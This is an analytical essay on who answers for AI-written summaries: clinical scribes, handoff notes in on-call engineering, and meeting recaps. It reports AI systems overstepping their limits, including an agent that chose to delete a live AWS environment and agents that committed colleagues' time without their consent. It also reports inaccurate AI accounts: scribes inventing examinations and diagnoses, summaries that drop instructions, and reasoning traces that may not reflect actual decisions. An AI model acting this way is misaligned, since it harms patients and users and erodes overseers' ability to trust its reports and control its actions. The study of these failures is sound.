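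The software had recorded patients' own statements about themselves as if a clinician had observed them. Suppose a woman says on the phone that her sore calf isn't swollen, and the note lists "no calf swelling" under "Examination". A colleague deciding whether she needs a scan for a blood clot will probably give that line more weight than if the note had recorded it as her own observation.

The doctor who took the call knows that there was no examination, so she is well placed to catch the error. But every detail in the section may match what the patient told her, with only the heading wrong. If she reads the draft looking for wrong facts, she could easily approve it.

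The researchers could not tell how many of the other consultations were remote, so the ten cases show that the error happens but not how often. The company behind the scribe could probably prevent most cases by leaving out the examination section for phone appointments.

### Why the error rate depends on the reviewer

The 31.3% depended heavily on the instructions the models followed. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review about a fifth of the notes again, with 1,295 possible errors. This time it was told to keep any error, even a minor one, that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

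| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Keep if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The first and last rows use the same model, notes and transcripts, so the change of instruction alone raised the share of upheld errors from 9.3% to 79.0%. For example, the full panel upheld only 4.3% of errors involving text under the wrong heading, because a reviewer can nearly always argue that the information is in the note somewhere. The second instruction raised this to 88.5%, because most people would still want the text moved.

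The first instruction yields a count of errors that are hard to dispute, while the second is closer to what a signer is supposed to do, so neither rate is the true one. By the second standard, a doctor would find something to correct in almost every note.

The strict method also probably undercounts omissions. The panel upheld 32.2% of alleged dose errors but only 6.1% of alleged omissions. Unlike a wrong dose, an omission counts as an error only if the fact belonged in the note, and a reviewer can often argue that it didn't.

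### What doctors find in their own notes

Doctors who were in the room are better placed to judge omissions. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts from their own clinics.

Of the AI scribe's drafts, 18% had omissions, 11.5% had invented statements, and 9.3% had real remarks that were misattributed or didn't belong in the note. In 19 drafts (5.3%), the doctor thought an error could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One of these left out a CT scan the doctor had discussed, and another listed diabetes that the patient did not have.

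The Davis figure of 18% is close to the 15.4% of notes in which Fox's panel verified an omission. This may be a coincidence, since the products, patients and standards were different. The Davis figure is probably an underestimate, because doctors could report only the omissions they remembered, and they typically assessed a draft about four hours after the visit. The doctors were also volunteers, and most assessed fewer drafts than requested.

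The scribe company supplied editing data for 960 notes. Doctors typically changed 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Leaving a note unchanged isn't necessarily careless, because the doctors had found nothing of concern in about two thirds of the drafts they assessed. But Taylor's team did not report whether the faulty drafts were the ones that doctors edited. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%, so a signature can evidently stand for very different amounts of checking.

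In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey from August 2025, 55% of the 141 British family doctors who used scribes thought the notes were better than standard ones. But 32% said errors occurred often or always.

### Comparing scribes with human note-takers

An error rate for AI notes means little without one for the notes that doctors write themselves. Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration compared AI notes with human ones, though they measured quality rather than counting errors. They recorded five simulated primary care visits and had 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians write notes from the recordings (UW Medicine, 2026).

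Thirty raters scored human and AI notes on a 50-point scale without knowing which were which, and the human notes scored higher in all five cases, RT Magazine reports. For a case of acute back pain, the human notes averaged 43.8 points and the AI notes 20.3, according to The Hospitalist.

This is strong evidence that clinicians can write better notes than these scribes, but weaker evidence that they usually do, because the human note-takers listened to a recording and did not have to run a clinic at the same time. The audio was also difficult. According to NEJM Clinician, speakers had accents in two of the visits, both speakers wore masks in one, and one recording was noisy. The scoring scale also has a poor record. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study of emergency department notes in which two raters' scores on the scale's original version had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would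 be perfect. Still, a gap of 23 points is hard to attribute to noisy scoring.

Reddy's team concluded that clinicians should treat AI notes as drafts to review and edit, which puts the burden of checking back on the signer. Rebecca Andrews, a physician who was not involved in the study, told TechTarget in *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* that the time doctors save on writing now goes into reviewing. When one of her patients said she could try to eat more meat for protein, the scribe recorded the patient as a vegetarian.

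### Do signers catch the errors?

Fox and colleagues did not measure how many of the errors a signing clinician would catch, and they call such a study the obvious next step. The closest evidence is a 2025 simulation by Joshua Biro and colleagues, in which doctors checked AI-drafted replies to patients' messages.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the design. Twenty primary care physicians each received 18 messages from fictitious patients, with a draft reply to each. They could edit a draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors that the researchers considered significant:

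- a mistake in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and on average a doctor missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one doctor corrected all four drafts. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

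As with the nurses' revision rates in Taiwan, a draft that has been edited has not necessarily been checked. If at least 13 doctors missed an error and at most nine sent the draft unedited, at least four edited the draft but left the error in.

The doctors knew that no real patient would read their replies, so they may have taken less care than usual. They also had not met these patients, whereas a doctor who signs a scribe's note has just spoken to the patient and might notice more. But the doctors had everything they needed on the screen, with the patient's message next to the draft, while a doctor checking a scribe's note often has to rely on memory. The exact percentages may not apply to scribe notes, but they make it hard to assume that a qualified reader will catch most serious errors.

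Biro's team suspected automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. Fourteen of the 18 drafts were fine, and a run of good drafts gives a reader less reason to stay alert. Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, made the same point to Medical Economics in *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). He asked whether he would be fully attentive to a fiftieth note after 49 perfect ones and said, "If I'm human, the answer is no." His hospital has no technical way to confirm that a physician has read a note before signing it.

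This could cancel out some of the benefit of better software. The earlier calculation with two checks assumed that each worker catches a fixed share of errors, but workers may catch a smaller share when errors are rarer. In an invented example, an early scribe makes serious errors in 12 of every 100 notes. The doctors are used to finding mistakes and catch three quarters of them, so three faulty notes reach the record. A newer version makes serious errors in four of every 100 notes, but the doctors have relaxed and catch one, so three faulty notes still reach the record.

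Nobody has shown that clinicians' vigilance falls that steeply with AI scribes. If it fell more slowly, the better software would still make patients safer, though by less than one would expect from its error rate.

### Finding what is not in the note

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro (2025) tested two commercial scribes on scripts based on 11 real appointments. Doctors in training found errors in 31 of the 44 draft notes. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

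The paper argues that omissions may also be the hardest errors for clinicians to find. A doctor who reads "left knee" when the patient's right knee hurts only has to recognise that the words are wrong. But if the note leaves out the patient's weight loss, she has to recall it with nothing on the page to remind her, which is harder when she reviews her notes after seeing several more patients.

AI checkers have a similar weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), tested "judges", language models that read the transcript and the draft and report problems. Companies use them because people cannot check millions of notes. The researchers copied complete notes and made one change to each copy, either removing, adding or altering a fact. They measured how often a judge gave the faulty copy the lower score, counting ties as half.

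Eight versions of a judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on the added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on the missing ones, where guessing would score 0.5. These judges could reason only briefly before answering. When the researchers let one of them reason for much longer, its score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67, which is still poor.

Fox and colleagues explain that asking "is anything missing?" gives the judge nothing specific to check, because an omission leaves no text to compare with the transcript. They got better results when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. The best version, which combined both steps in a single instruction, flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones.

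If these rates held in a clinic with 1,000 notes, 150 of which had an omission, the checker would flag about 55 of the 150 and miss the other 95 or so. It would also flag about 53 complete notes, so roughly half the alerts would be false alarms. The rates did not hold when the researchers tried the checker on notes from the three commercial scribes, so a hospital would first have to adjust the checker using its own notes.

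The team also tested a judge that Composo uses in its production work. Its instructions stated that "Omissions are NOT errors". A company may have good reasons for this, since every useful note leaves something out. But a hospital that sees a low error rate from such a judge might not realise that the rate excludes omissions.

It is less clear that people share this weakness. Fox and colleagues point out that the doctors in the patient-message simulation caught roughly a quarter to a third of both omissions and false statements, which is evidence against omissions always being harder for people to catch. But the simulation does not test the argument about memory, because the warning signs were in the patient's message and the doctors could reread it. A doctor who has only the draft at the end of the day has a harder task.

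She could make it easier the way the researchers did for the AI, by deciding what should be in the note before reading it. Fox and colleagues recommend that signers ask whether the note includes the diagnosis the doctor gave the patient, whether the allergies and doses match the conversation, and whether the examination and the tests described as done actually took place. These questions replace a vague search for gaps with a few definite checks, but nobody has tested whether they help clinicians catch more errors.

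### When doctors do not recognise their own notes

A doctor's memory also matters after she has signed the note, because a colleague who is puzzled by a line a month later may call to ask what she meant. In 2026, Lucas Seuren, Robin Williams and Kathrin Cresswell of the University of Edinburgh reviewed 27 articles on AI scribes. Medical Economics reports that they found accounts of clinicians who did not recognise their own notes or did not remember the patient at the next visit.

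These accounts are anecdotal. Only 13 of the 27 articles were empirical studies, and the reviewers say their discussion of risks draws mostly on editorials and opinion pieces. Doctors forgot patients before AI scribes existed, but scribes plausibly make this worse. The reviewers describe physicians as turning from authors into editors, and Wachter said that typing a note used to remind him, mid-sentence, of something he had forgotten to ask.

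Writing the note gave the doctor a second chance to think about the case and may have helped her remember it. If the scribe takes that away, she may be less able to notice an omission on the day or answer a colleague's question later. She remains accountable for the note but can say little more about it than anyone else who reads it.

The patient may then be the only person who remembers the conversation well enough to correct the record. Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, warned in August 2026 that scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong and that patients were often the ones who noticed. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a scribe that dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which means no damage to the coating of the nerves. A patient who knew the result could spot the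 error, but another doctor reading the signed note would have little reason to doubt it.

### A false diabetes diagnosis in London

A case from London shows how far an error can spread after someone has noticed it. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his mid-twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening even though he did not have diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and went through his records with him.

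The man then requested his full records and found an entry marked as "generated by Annie AI". Annie is a tool from the company Anima Health that summarises letters and other documents arriving at a family doctor's practice, not a scribe. Its summaries therefore carry information from the hospital to the practice. The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary omitted this and instead described chest pain, likely angina and type 2 diabetes, with a list of drugs and doses. It gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, Health City.

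Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the National Health Service (NHS), told Nolan that the practice made limited use of supervised AI and that a person reviewed every document before filing it. He called the incident "a one-off case of human error". Noble said that the staff member checking the entry, a medical summariser, had spotted the mistake and begun to correct it, but was then distracted and saved the original version.

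If that account is right, the reviewer recognised the error, so automation bias was not the problem. The check failed at the last step, when the correction should have gone into the record. Telling staff to read more carefully can't prevent this. It would help more if the software discarded the original draft once someone started to correct it, or prompted the reviewer to confirm which version to file.

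Another NHS worker disagreed with Noble's emphasis and told Nolan that such human mistakes are "fairly inevitable" if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both explanations can be true, since the summariser saved the wrong version but the software had produced it. Anima Health did not respond to Nolan's questions, so it is unclear why the software invented an entire medical history. Noble's account comes from the organisation whose check had failed, and Nolan's article cites no log that would confirm it.

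Once the entry was in the record, it looked like any other diagnosis. The eye screening invitation was presumably based on it, and the people who sent the invitation had no reason to doubt that the man had diabetes. Fortunately, he knew he did not have the disease, so he realized from the letter that something was wrong. He would not have received a letter to alert him if the summary had instead left out a real diagnosis.

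### Who should answer for a signed note

One view is that the person who signs the note should answer for it. The signer is usually the only person who both heard the patient and read the draft, so only she can notice if it lists an aspirin allergy the patient never mentioned. Making one person answerable also gives the patient someone to complain to and the doctor a reason to read the draft properly. The quality of the software doesn't excuse a doctor who chooses to sign a note without reading it.

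Others argue that companies and employers must share responsibility. Andrews called for "shared accountability" between clinicians and the companies that sell scribes. Biro points out that American health facilities have to test these products themselves because there is no standard method, and that the software is often secret and keeps changing. A doctor can correct one note, but only the company can stop its scribe from adding examinations to the notes of telephone calls. Only the employer can decide how many patients she sees in an afternoon, which affects how much time she has to check her notes.

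The patient-message simulation supports this second view. If 13 of 20 doctors miss the same error, an employer that disciplines one of them applies a standard that most of her colleagues would fail. The company and the employer could have predicted that many signers would miss such errors, even if not which ones. A defender of the first view could reply that common carelessness is still careless, and that doctors would check better if they expected consequences. That reply might hold for drafts that doctors sign without reading, but it is less convincing when a draft omits something that a tired doctor has honestly forgotten.

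When three parties share responsibility, each can blame the other two. Sharing works better under the rule applied earlier to the ward, that each party answers for what it could have prevented. In the telephone cases, the doctor should answer for signing a note about an examination she knew had not happened. The company should answer for a product that makes this error repeatedly. The employer should answer for whether anyone checks a sample of signed notes against the recordings, since that would reveal a pattern no single doctor can see. In London, the summariser would answer for saving the wrong version, Anima Health for the invented history, and the practice for using a system in which one distraction could put that history in the record.

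Fox and colleagues report that NHS England guidance requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, and to audit their notes regularly. But there is no agreed method for calculating that rate. A supplier could tell its reviewers to dismiss any error they can find an argument against, or to count every error worth correcting, and either resulting rate would appear to meet the requirement.

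## AI summaries for on-call engineers and teams across time zones

In hospitals, the person who signs a note or shift report is usually the one handing off the work. When software engineers hand off an outage, careful teams also require the incoming engineer to accept responsibility, preferably aloud. This matters more now that AI systems write handoff notes, because an engineer can read a note without agreeing to take charge.

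When a service fails, at any hour, monitoring software alerts the on-call engineer. Some companies pass this duty between continents so that each team works mainly during its own day. *Passing the Baton* (Kent, Tuptuk and Becker, 2026) calls this the "follow-the-sun" model. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a 2026 talk on keeping Anthropic's Claude models running, Palcuie describes a rotation in which London hands off to the US West Coast at 6 p.m. The engineers get more sleep, but an outage that outlasts one team's working day passes between people who may rarely meet.

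### Accepting command aloud

Google's *Managing Incidents*, a chapter on how the company handles outages, begins with a fictional example. Mary, the on-call engineer, is too busy with the fault to tell anyone what she is doing. At 3:30 a.m. she wakes a colleague, who calls another engineer, Malcolm. He tries to help by changing the live system without asking Mary, and the last working servers fail.

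To prevent this, Google appoints an incident commander, who tracks the whole situation, assigns the other roles and holds any role that nobody else has taken. Only the operations team may change the system. The commander also keeps a shared document on the state of the outage, which newcomers can read.

At the end of the workday, the incident commander hands off by phone or video call. Once the incoming commander knows the situation, the outgoing one says, "You're now the incident commander, okay?" and stays on the call until the other person firmly accepts. Everyone else working on the outage then learns who is in charge. In Google's example, the team starts looking for replacements at 5 p.m., holds a short conference call at 5:45 and hands off to an office across the Atlantic at 6.

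Suppose an engineer in London instead posts her notes at 6 p.m. and goes home, while her colleague in San Francisco is stuck on a train with no signal. According to the rota, the outage is now his, but nobody is dealing with it. Under Google's rule, she would have found this out before leaving.

An incoming engineer can accept command without having understood the briefing. The Chicago interns thought their handoffs had gone well even when the most important point had not got across, and an engineer can similarly say "okay" to a briefing that left out a warning. But the rule makes clear who has to act from 6 p.m.

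### When the incoming engineer only reads

GitLab's *Handoffs and Continuity*, a page in the software company's staff handbook, also treats a handoff as a formal transfer of responsibility. It recommends a 15-to-20-minute conversation in which the outgoing engineer checks that the incoming engineer has understood. The outgoing engineer should explain what they have tried, where they are stuck and what they would do next. In GitLab's example, an engineer has restarted a payment service twice, suspects a fault in code released four hours earlier and suggests returning to the previous version. The incoming engineer can see the reasoning and disagree with it.

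If the two can't talk, the outgoing engineer posts detailed notes in the on-call channel and sends the next person a direct message. The next person acknowledges having the information. This is weaker than Google's rule, because someone can have the information without agreeing to take charge. GitLab's page also has no instructions for the outgoing engineer if nobody replies.

Some teams hand off almost entirely in writing. Kent and colleagues interviewed six people who respond to cyberattacks. One works from home and avoids spoken handoffs at 7 a.m. because others in the house may be asleep. Another said that something written at 9:00 might be out of date by 9:30. In an incident lasting three days and nights, the incoming team would have to read six earlier handovers to get the full context. One interviewee had seen teams begin to ignore the older ones.

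An AI summary of all six would be useful. But if it left something out, the incoming team would probably never see it, because they would have even less reason to open the originals. One interviewee suggested a simpler solution, an entry that stays in every new handover until someone removes it. This would suit a standing instruction such as "do not restart this server until we have copied its memory", which would no longer depend on a tired engineer or a language model to repeat it.

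Kent and colleagues also drafted a handover template in which the incoming team confirms that it received and understood the information, and both team leaders sign. Five of the six interviewees preferred it to a shorter checklist. The interviews identify problems that other teams could look for, but they can't show how common those problems are. Nobody has tested whether the template reduces mistakes.

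### What Google's agents do during an outage

Google now uses AI agents on top of this procedure. Malesevic and Heiser describe them in *AI in SRE*, a company blog post about site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping online services running. They say the agents monitor and summarise the chats, videos and documents that engineers use during an incident. The agents also write handoff documents for the next engineer, draft the postmortem (the written review after an incident) and manage communications inside and outside the company.

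Another agent, AI Operator, investigates alerts before a person does. *AI in SRE*, a longer white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, explains that the agent can fix minor incidents by itself but needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. If it can't find the cause, it alerts an engineer and posts its entire investigation history, so the engineer doesn't have to repeat the same checks. But because the agent's approach has just failed, the history could also lead the engineer to keep pursuing the wrong explanation.

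The white paper acknowledges several risks of using AI in live systems. An agent's mistake can spread faster and further than a person's, and an agent that reacts to a fault may make it worse. Incomplete data can skew an agent's conclusions, attackers may manipulate it, and its knowledge can go out of date as the systems change. The paper's list does not include the risk that a handoff document leaves out something important.

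Google's rules for agents would help an investigator after an incident. Each agent must have its own identity, separate from any engineer's, and a record of its actions that no one can alter. Without a separate identity, an agent working through an engineer's account could delete a server and the log would show only the engineer's name. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also want agents to log their "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works. This is weaker evidence than a record of commands, because the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the model's decision.

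An engineer's approval can affect more than the current incident. When an engineer declares an outage under control, Google's software suggests a description of the fix, which the engineer can accept, change or reject. Google adds the answer to the "golden" data it uses to judge its agents. If a tired engineer accepts a wrong description at the end of a shift, Google may later mark an agent down for getting the same problem right. According to the white paper, engineers who have to review too much AI-written code will start to approve it without proper checking, and the same could happen with these suggestions.

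Google reports benefits mostly in diagnosis. In a controlled comparison, engineers given an AI-generated theory of the cause took 10% less time on average to limit the damage. Google credits AI-assembled dashboards with a reduction of about 44%, but only for the incidents they support, which may be easier to diagnose. Neither document reports how often the agents' handoff notes are wrong or incomplete.

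### Handoff notes at Anthropic

Palcuie considers shift handoffs "probably the single most uncomplicated win" from using Claude in on-call work. His team's engineers write down what they are doing, step by step, in a shared channel. At the end of the London day, Claude condenses the 200 to 400 messages there into a paragraph with links to the original threads.

He bases his judgement on about a year of practice, without error counts, and he works for the company that makes Claude. But he devotes much of the talk to Claude's failures, which makes him more credible. The summary also can't include anything an engineer does without posting it in the channel.

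Palcuie trusts Claude much less to explain why something broke. The servers that run Claude save intermediate results while answering a user, so that they don't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new fragment of text. If they lose these results, they must redo the work, and the number of requests roughly doubles just as errors appear. When shown the graph, Claude repeatedly concluded that demand had risen and that the team needed more servers, but the fault had caused the extra requests.

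Palcuie says he has corrected this six or seven times. He can add the correction to Claude's standing notes, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in other situations too. He says a new team member would immediately believe the wrong explanation. If it reached a handoff note as "errors due to high demand", engineers in San Francisco might spend their morning adding servers. The phrase could mislead the incoming engineer just as "due to heart failure" could mislead a ward doctor.

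To reduce this risk, Palcuie suggests telling Claude to stick to summarising. That should stop it adding its own diagnosis, but if an engineer has already pasted Claude's theory into the channel, the summary may repeat it as the team's view.

Claude can also catch problems that an engineer might miss. On New Year's Eve, it investigated a burst of server errors and found about 200 accounts that were all sending exactly 22 images. It then found that they belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same period, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have reported a software bug and investigated no further.

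Claude made this discovery from the server logs, not from another engineer's account. Incoming engineers can also check a handoff note against the logs. They can confirm within seconds that errors fell after a change at 5:15, which a night nurse usually can't do with a patient's history. But the logs won't show why the outgoing engineer decided to leave a particular machine alone.

A small test from *AutoDataBench* (2026) shows that even a simple handoff summary can go wrong. An agent has to read a night's alert emails and list the critical incidents still open at 7 a.m., using the latest message about each one because a later email may announce that an incident is over. Two of six attempts succeeded. The test is artificial, and six attempts are too few to estimate an error rate, but a company should still check that its software can distinguish open incidents from closed ones before engineers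 rely on its handoff notes.

### Keeping everyone's picture up to date

Lorin Hochstein argues in Surfing Complexity's *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* (2026) that companies are automating only part of incident response. Their tools look for the cause of an outage and try to fix it, but as far as Hochstein can tell, none of them does the incident commander's job of coordinating the people involved.

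An engineer who fixates on one theory may keep pursuing it after it has stopped being useful, and AI coding tools do this too. The usual protection is a colleague who asks how the team knows that the problem isn't something else. Hochstein thinks no single agent will ever escape fixation completely, so a company, which has to recover from every outage, will always need several responders, whether people or agents, and somebody to keep them working from the same understanding.

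Hochstein offers no measurements to support a prediction as strong as "ever." A company could also run several agents with different theories, but it would then need to coordinate them, which supports the broader point.

Hochstein's point about summaries applies however good the model is. An AI tool can tell a newcomer what is going on, but only when asked, and even a correct answer soon goes out of date. Suppose a summary at 5:40 p.m. correctly reports that engineers have turned off a faulty feature. At 5:52, one of them turns it back on as a test. The incoming commander reads the summary at 6:00, sees new errors and wrongly rules out that feature as the cause.

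Even if software updated the summary every minute, the commander would still have to notice that a line had changed. Hochstein wants a tool that recognises when responders have lost track and steps in, which would need some model of what each responder believes. Google's agents monitor incident chats and manage communications, which is part of the coordination Hochstein found missing, but Malesevic and Heiser do not describe them as identifying who has misunderstood the situation. For now, the commander probably still has to do that, and a spoken handoff is a good opportunity.

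### Woken for code that nobody has read

The incoming engineer is in the hardest position when an AI agent hands over work that no person has ever understood. Bird (2026) imagines such a case in *AI Coded It, AI Shipped It, Who Owns It?*, a post on the blog of PagerDuty, which sells alerting software to on-call teams. At 03:47 one night in 2027, an alert wakes an engineer. One AI agent wrote the code that failed, and another released it. The code passed every test, so nobody read it. A third agent has already tried and failed to fix the problem.

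PagerDuty's motto has been "Code It, Ship It, Own It" for years. Engineers answered for their code because they had written it and so understood it. Bird accepts that agents are taking over coding and shipping, but tells engineers that "you will still Own It".

Bird is right that someone has to deal with the outage at 03:47, and the engineer who does is responsible for looking after the work. That doesn't necessarily make the engineer accountable for the fault. The engineer didn't write the code, choose the tests or decide that the code could go live without human review. A company that treats these two responsibilities as one could easily make the engineer its moral crumple zone. The managers who removed the human review should have to explain that decision, even if the engineer has to explain the response to the outage.

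Bird also cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation leaves people with the hardest cases while taking away the routine practice that would prepare them. Airlines require simulator training for this reason, and Bird recommends similar practice for engineers. Palcuie has the same worry about junior engineers who no longer deal with easy outages. Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google disagree, calling it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills artificially, and want engineers to design safeguards instead. But Google's system still passes a case to a person when AI Operator can't solve it, so at least some engineers will need those skills.

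PagerDuty has a commercial interest in this scenario, because the post recommends an agent that the company sells for investigating outages. The scenario is also a forecast, since, according to a footnote, PagerDuty does not yet let agents release its own code. AI-written code is already common, however. Bird cites preliminary figures from the research firm DX, in which AI-written code made up 51.9% of output at participating organisations in the second quarter of 2026.

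### The AWS interruption of December 2025

A dispute at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, concerned a 13-hour outage of one of its systems in mid-December, which the *Financial Times* reported in February 2026. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a live system, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called this and another outage "small but entirely foreseeable".

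In a public reply, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as calling the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

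| | *Financial Times* sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | An agent chose a destructive plan and nobody stopped it | Someone gave a role the wrong permissions |
| Who must explain | Engineers who let the agent act alone, managers who allowed it, and the makers of Kiro | Whoever set up or used the role |
| Natural remedy | A person approves an agent's plan before it acts | Correct the permissions and check access more carefully |

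Both accounts could be true. Kiro could not have deleted anything without permission, but a human engineer with the same permission might never have chosen to delete a live environment. Calling the outage user error identifies one condition that made it possible, but leaves open whether the agent's plan was reasonable.

Amazon employed the engineers and made the agent, so the company is accountable under either explanation. The dispute is over which people at Amazon must explain themselves and whether customers should worry about Kiro. Because Amazon sells such tools, it has a reason to want the explanation in the first column to be wrong. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't judge their motives or how much they saw.

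Amazon now requires peer review before anyone gets access to live systems. This remedy is more informative about accountability than Amazon's description of the cause. If one person's mistake were the whole problem, correcting that person's permissions might have been enough. By requiring review for everyone, Amazon implicitly accepted that its procedures had allowed the mistake to do damage.

Amazon's reply includes none of the records that could settle the matter, which would show Kiro's plan, the permissions it was using and whether anyone approved the deletion.

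A second dispute, in March 2026, concerned the wording of an internal Amazon document about outages on the company's shopping site. According to Fortune (2026), the document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting about the outages. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI did not cause it.

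The deletion may have corrected a mistake, but staff who read only the final version would not have known that a colleague had suspected AI, so they would have had no reason to ask about it. A record of who removed the phrase and why would have let them judge for themselves.

### Meeting recaps between distant offices

Project teams in different time zones face the same problem, usually without an alarm or an incident commander. They hand over much of their work in meetings that some members can't attend. *Understanding coordination in global software engineering* (2020) studied teams in Norway and China whose working days overlapped by only two to three hours. Testers in China wanted more meetings, but the managers in Norway were often too busy. One tester heard that the developers did not want interruptions. The teams also tried recording meetings, but the recordings had little value for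 colleagues who watched them afterwards.

Distance probably matters most when teams settle the details as they go. *Outsourcing in Global Software Development* (2026) distinguishes "agile" projects, which rely on intensive conversation once work starts, from structured ones, in which teams can follow detailed plans separately. An agile team with colleagues more than five hours away will make many decisions while some members are asleep.

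An AI recap is attractive because an absent colleague can read it in a few minutes. For *Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items* (2023), Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues built a prototype at Microsoft that produced two kinds of recap. One listed key points and tasks, and the other divided the whole meeting into chapters with links to the transcript. Seven employees tried both on their own recent meetings.

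Participants found the short list useful for reminders and for sharing decisions, but it often left out the discussion behind those decisions. One participant's group had debated its data at length and chosen a smaller dataset, but the recap included nothing about this. A colleague in another country who relied on the recap might have spent the next day working with the wrong data.

### Tasks for people who never agreed

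To find tasks, the prototype first used a model that classified each sentence of the transcript using about ten sentences of context. A second model rewrote the selected passage as a task, using perhaps 400 words of the surrounding conversation. If the group dropped the task half an hour later, that part of the meeting would have been outside the context given to either model. Current models can read a whole transcript, so this cause of error should now be much rarer.

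Every task also had fields for a name and a due date, which users could edit. In an invented example of how this could go wrong, someone at a meeting in Oslo says, "Mei knows the login tests, maybe she could look at them." Mei is asleep in Beijing. The recap lists the task as "Look at login tests", and a colleague tidying it up adds Mei's name and Friday's date. When she starts work, the team's task list shows a commitment she never made.

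Google's incident commander would have had to ask Mei and wait for her answer. A recap can skip that step without anyone deciding to. The speaker only made a suggestion, but the software wrote it down as a task, and the colleague thought he was recording what the meeting had agreed. If the tests are still broken on Friday, the record will make it look as if Mei failed to do her job.

One of the Microsoft participants wanted the tool to assign tasks to people in the notes and notify them by email, for greater accountability. Mei would then at least know about the task. But unless someone treats her silence as a refusal, she would still be answerable for work she may have no time to do.

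Mei's manager could assign her the task without her consent, because a manager has the authority to set priorities and can be asked why Mei should drop something else. In the example, nobody used that authority. A better tool could list the task as "proposed" until Mei accepts it or her manager assigns it. If it were still "proposed" on Friday, the team could see that it had no owner.

AI agents can make the same mistake without a meeting. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as members of a simulated organisation, lists failures in which an agent committed a colleague's time before they had agreed. In others, the agent relied on summaries or assumptions instead of asking the person who had the answer. An agent could book Mei's Friday based on the Oslo recap.

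### When the recap is the only account

A wrong recap is easiest to correct on the day of the meeting, when several people remember what happened, but those people need it least. Absent colleagues who depend on the recap can't tell that it is wrong, and they are unlikely to check it if recordings are as unhelpful to them as they were to the teams in Norway and China. After a few weeks, even the people who attended may rely on the recap to remember what they decided.

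The Microsoft study offers some support for the worry that a person's edit can make a recap look more reliable without making it more accurate. Four participants added a missing note or task, but three of them had to consult the transcript to think of one. Six of the seven participants were comfortable adding to or editing the recap even when they were unsure of the details or did not remember them clearly. Asthana and colleagues also warn that permanent, shareable recaps "could shift work obligations".

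Later summaries can then repeat the error. Palcuie has seen a "loss of truth" at Anthropic when AI-written postmortems circulate before anyone has checked them. His team now tells Claude to insert a to-do mark wherever it is uncertain, and a postmortem becomes official only after people have resolved every mark. Meeting recaps could use the same rule, but it would catch only the doubts that the model flags, so it would not have restored the missing decision about the dataset.

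Human notes can be wrong too, and a shared recap that everyone can correct may be better than one person's private notes. Some of the Microsoft participants also caught up on missed meetings by asking someone who had been there. If a recap replaces those conversations, the team loses a way to find out that two people left the meeting with different ideas of what they had agreed.

The evidence on recaps is limited. The seven Microsoft employees used older models, mostly for research meetings, and each took part in one 90-minute session. Nobody checked afterwards whether an absent colleague acted on a mistake in a recap, and the study of Norway and China predates AI recaps of this kind. Researchers could measure the problem by asking everyone named in a recap whether they had agreed to their tasks, then checking a month later which errors were still in the project's records.

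## AI agents that summarise their own work and lose instructions

An AI agent that works from a summary of its own earlier session can't check that summary against the original text, because the summary has replaced it. If a user tells the agent in the morning not to delete anything without permission, and the noon summary leaves this out, the agent may carry on in the afternoon as if the user had never said it.

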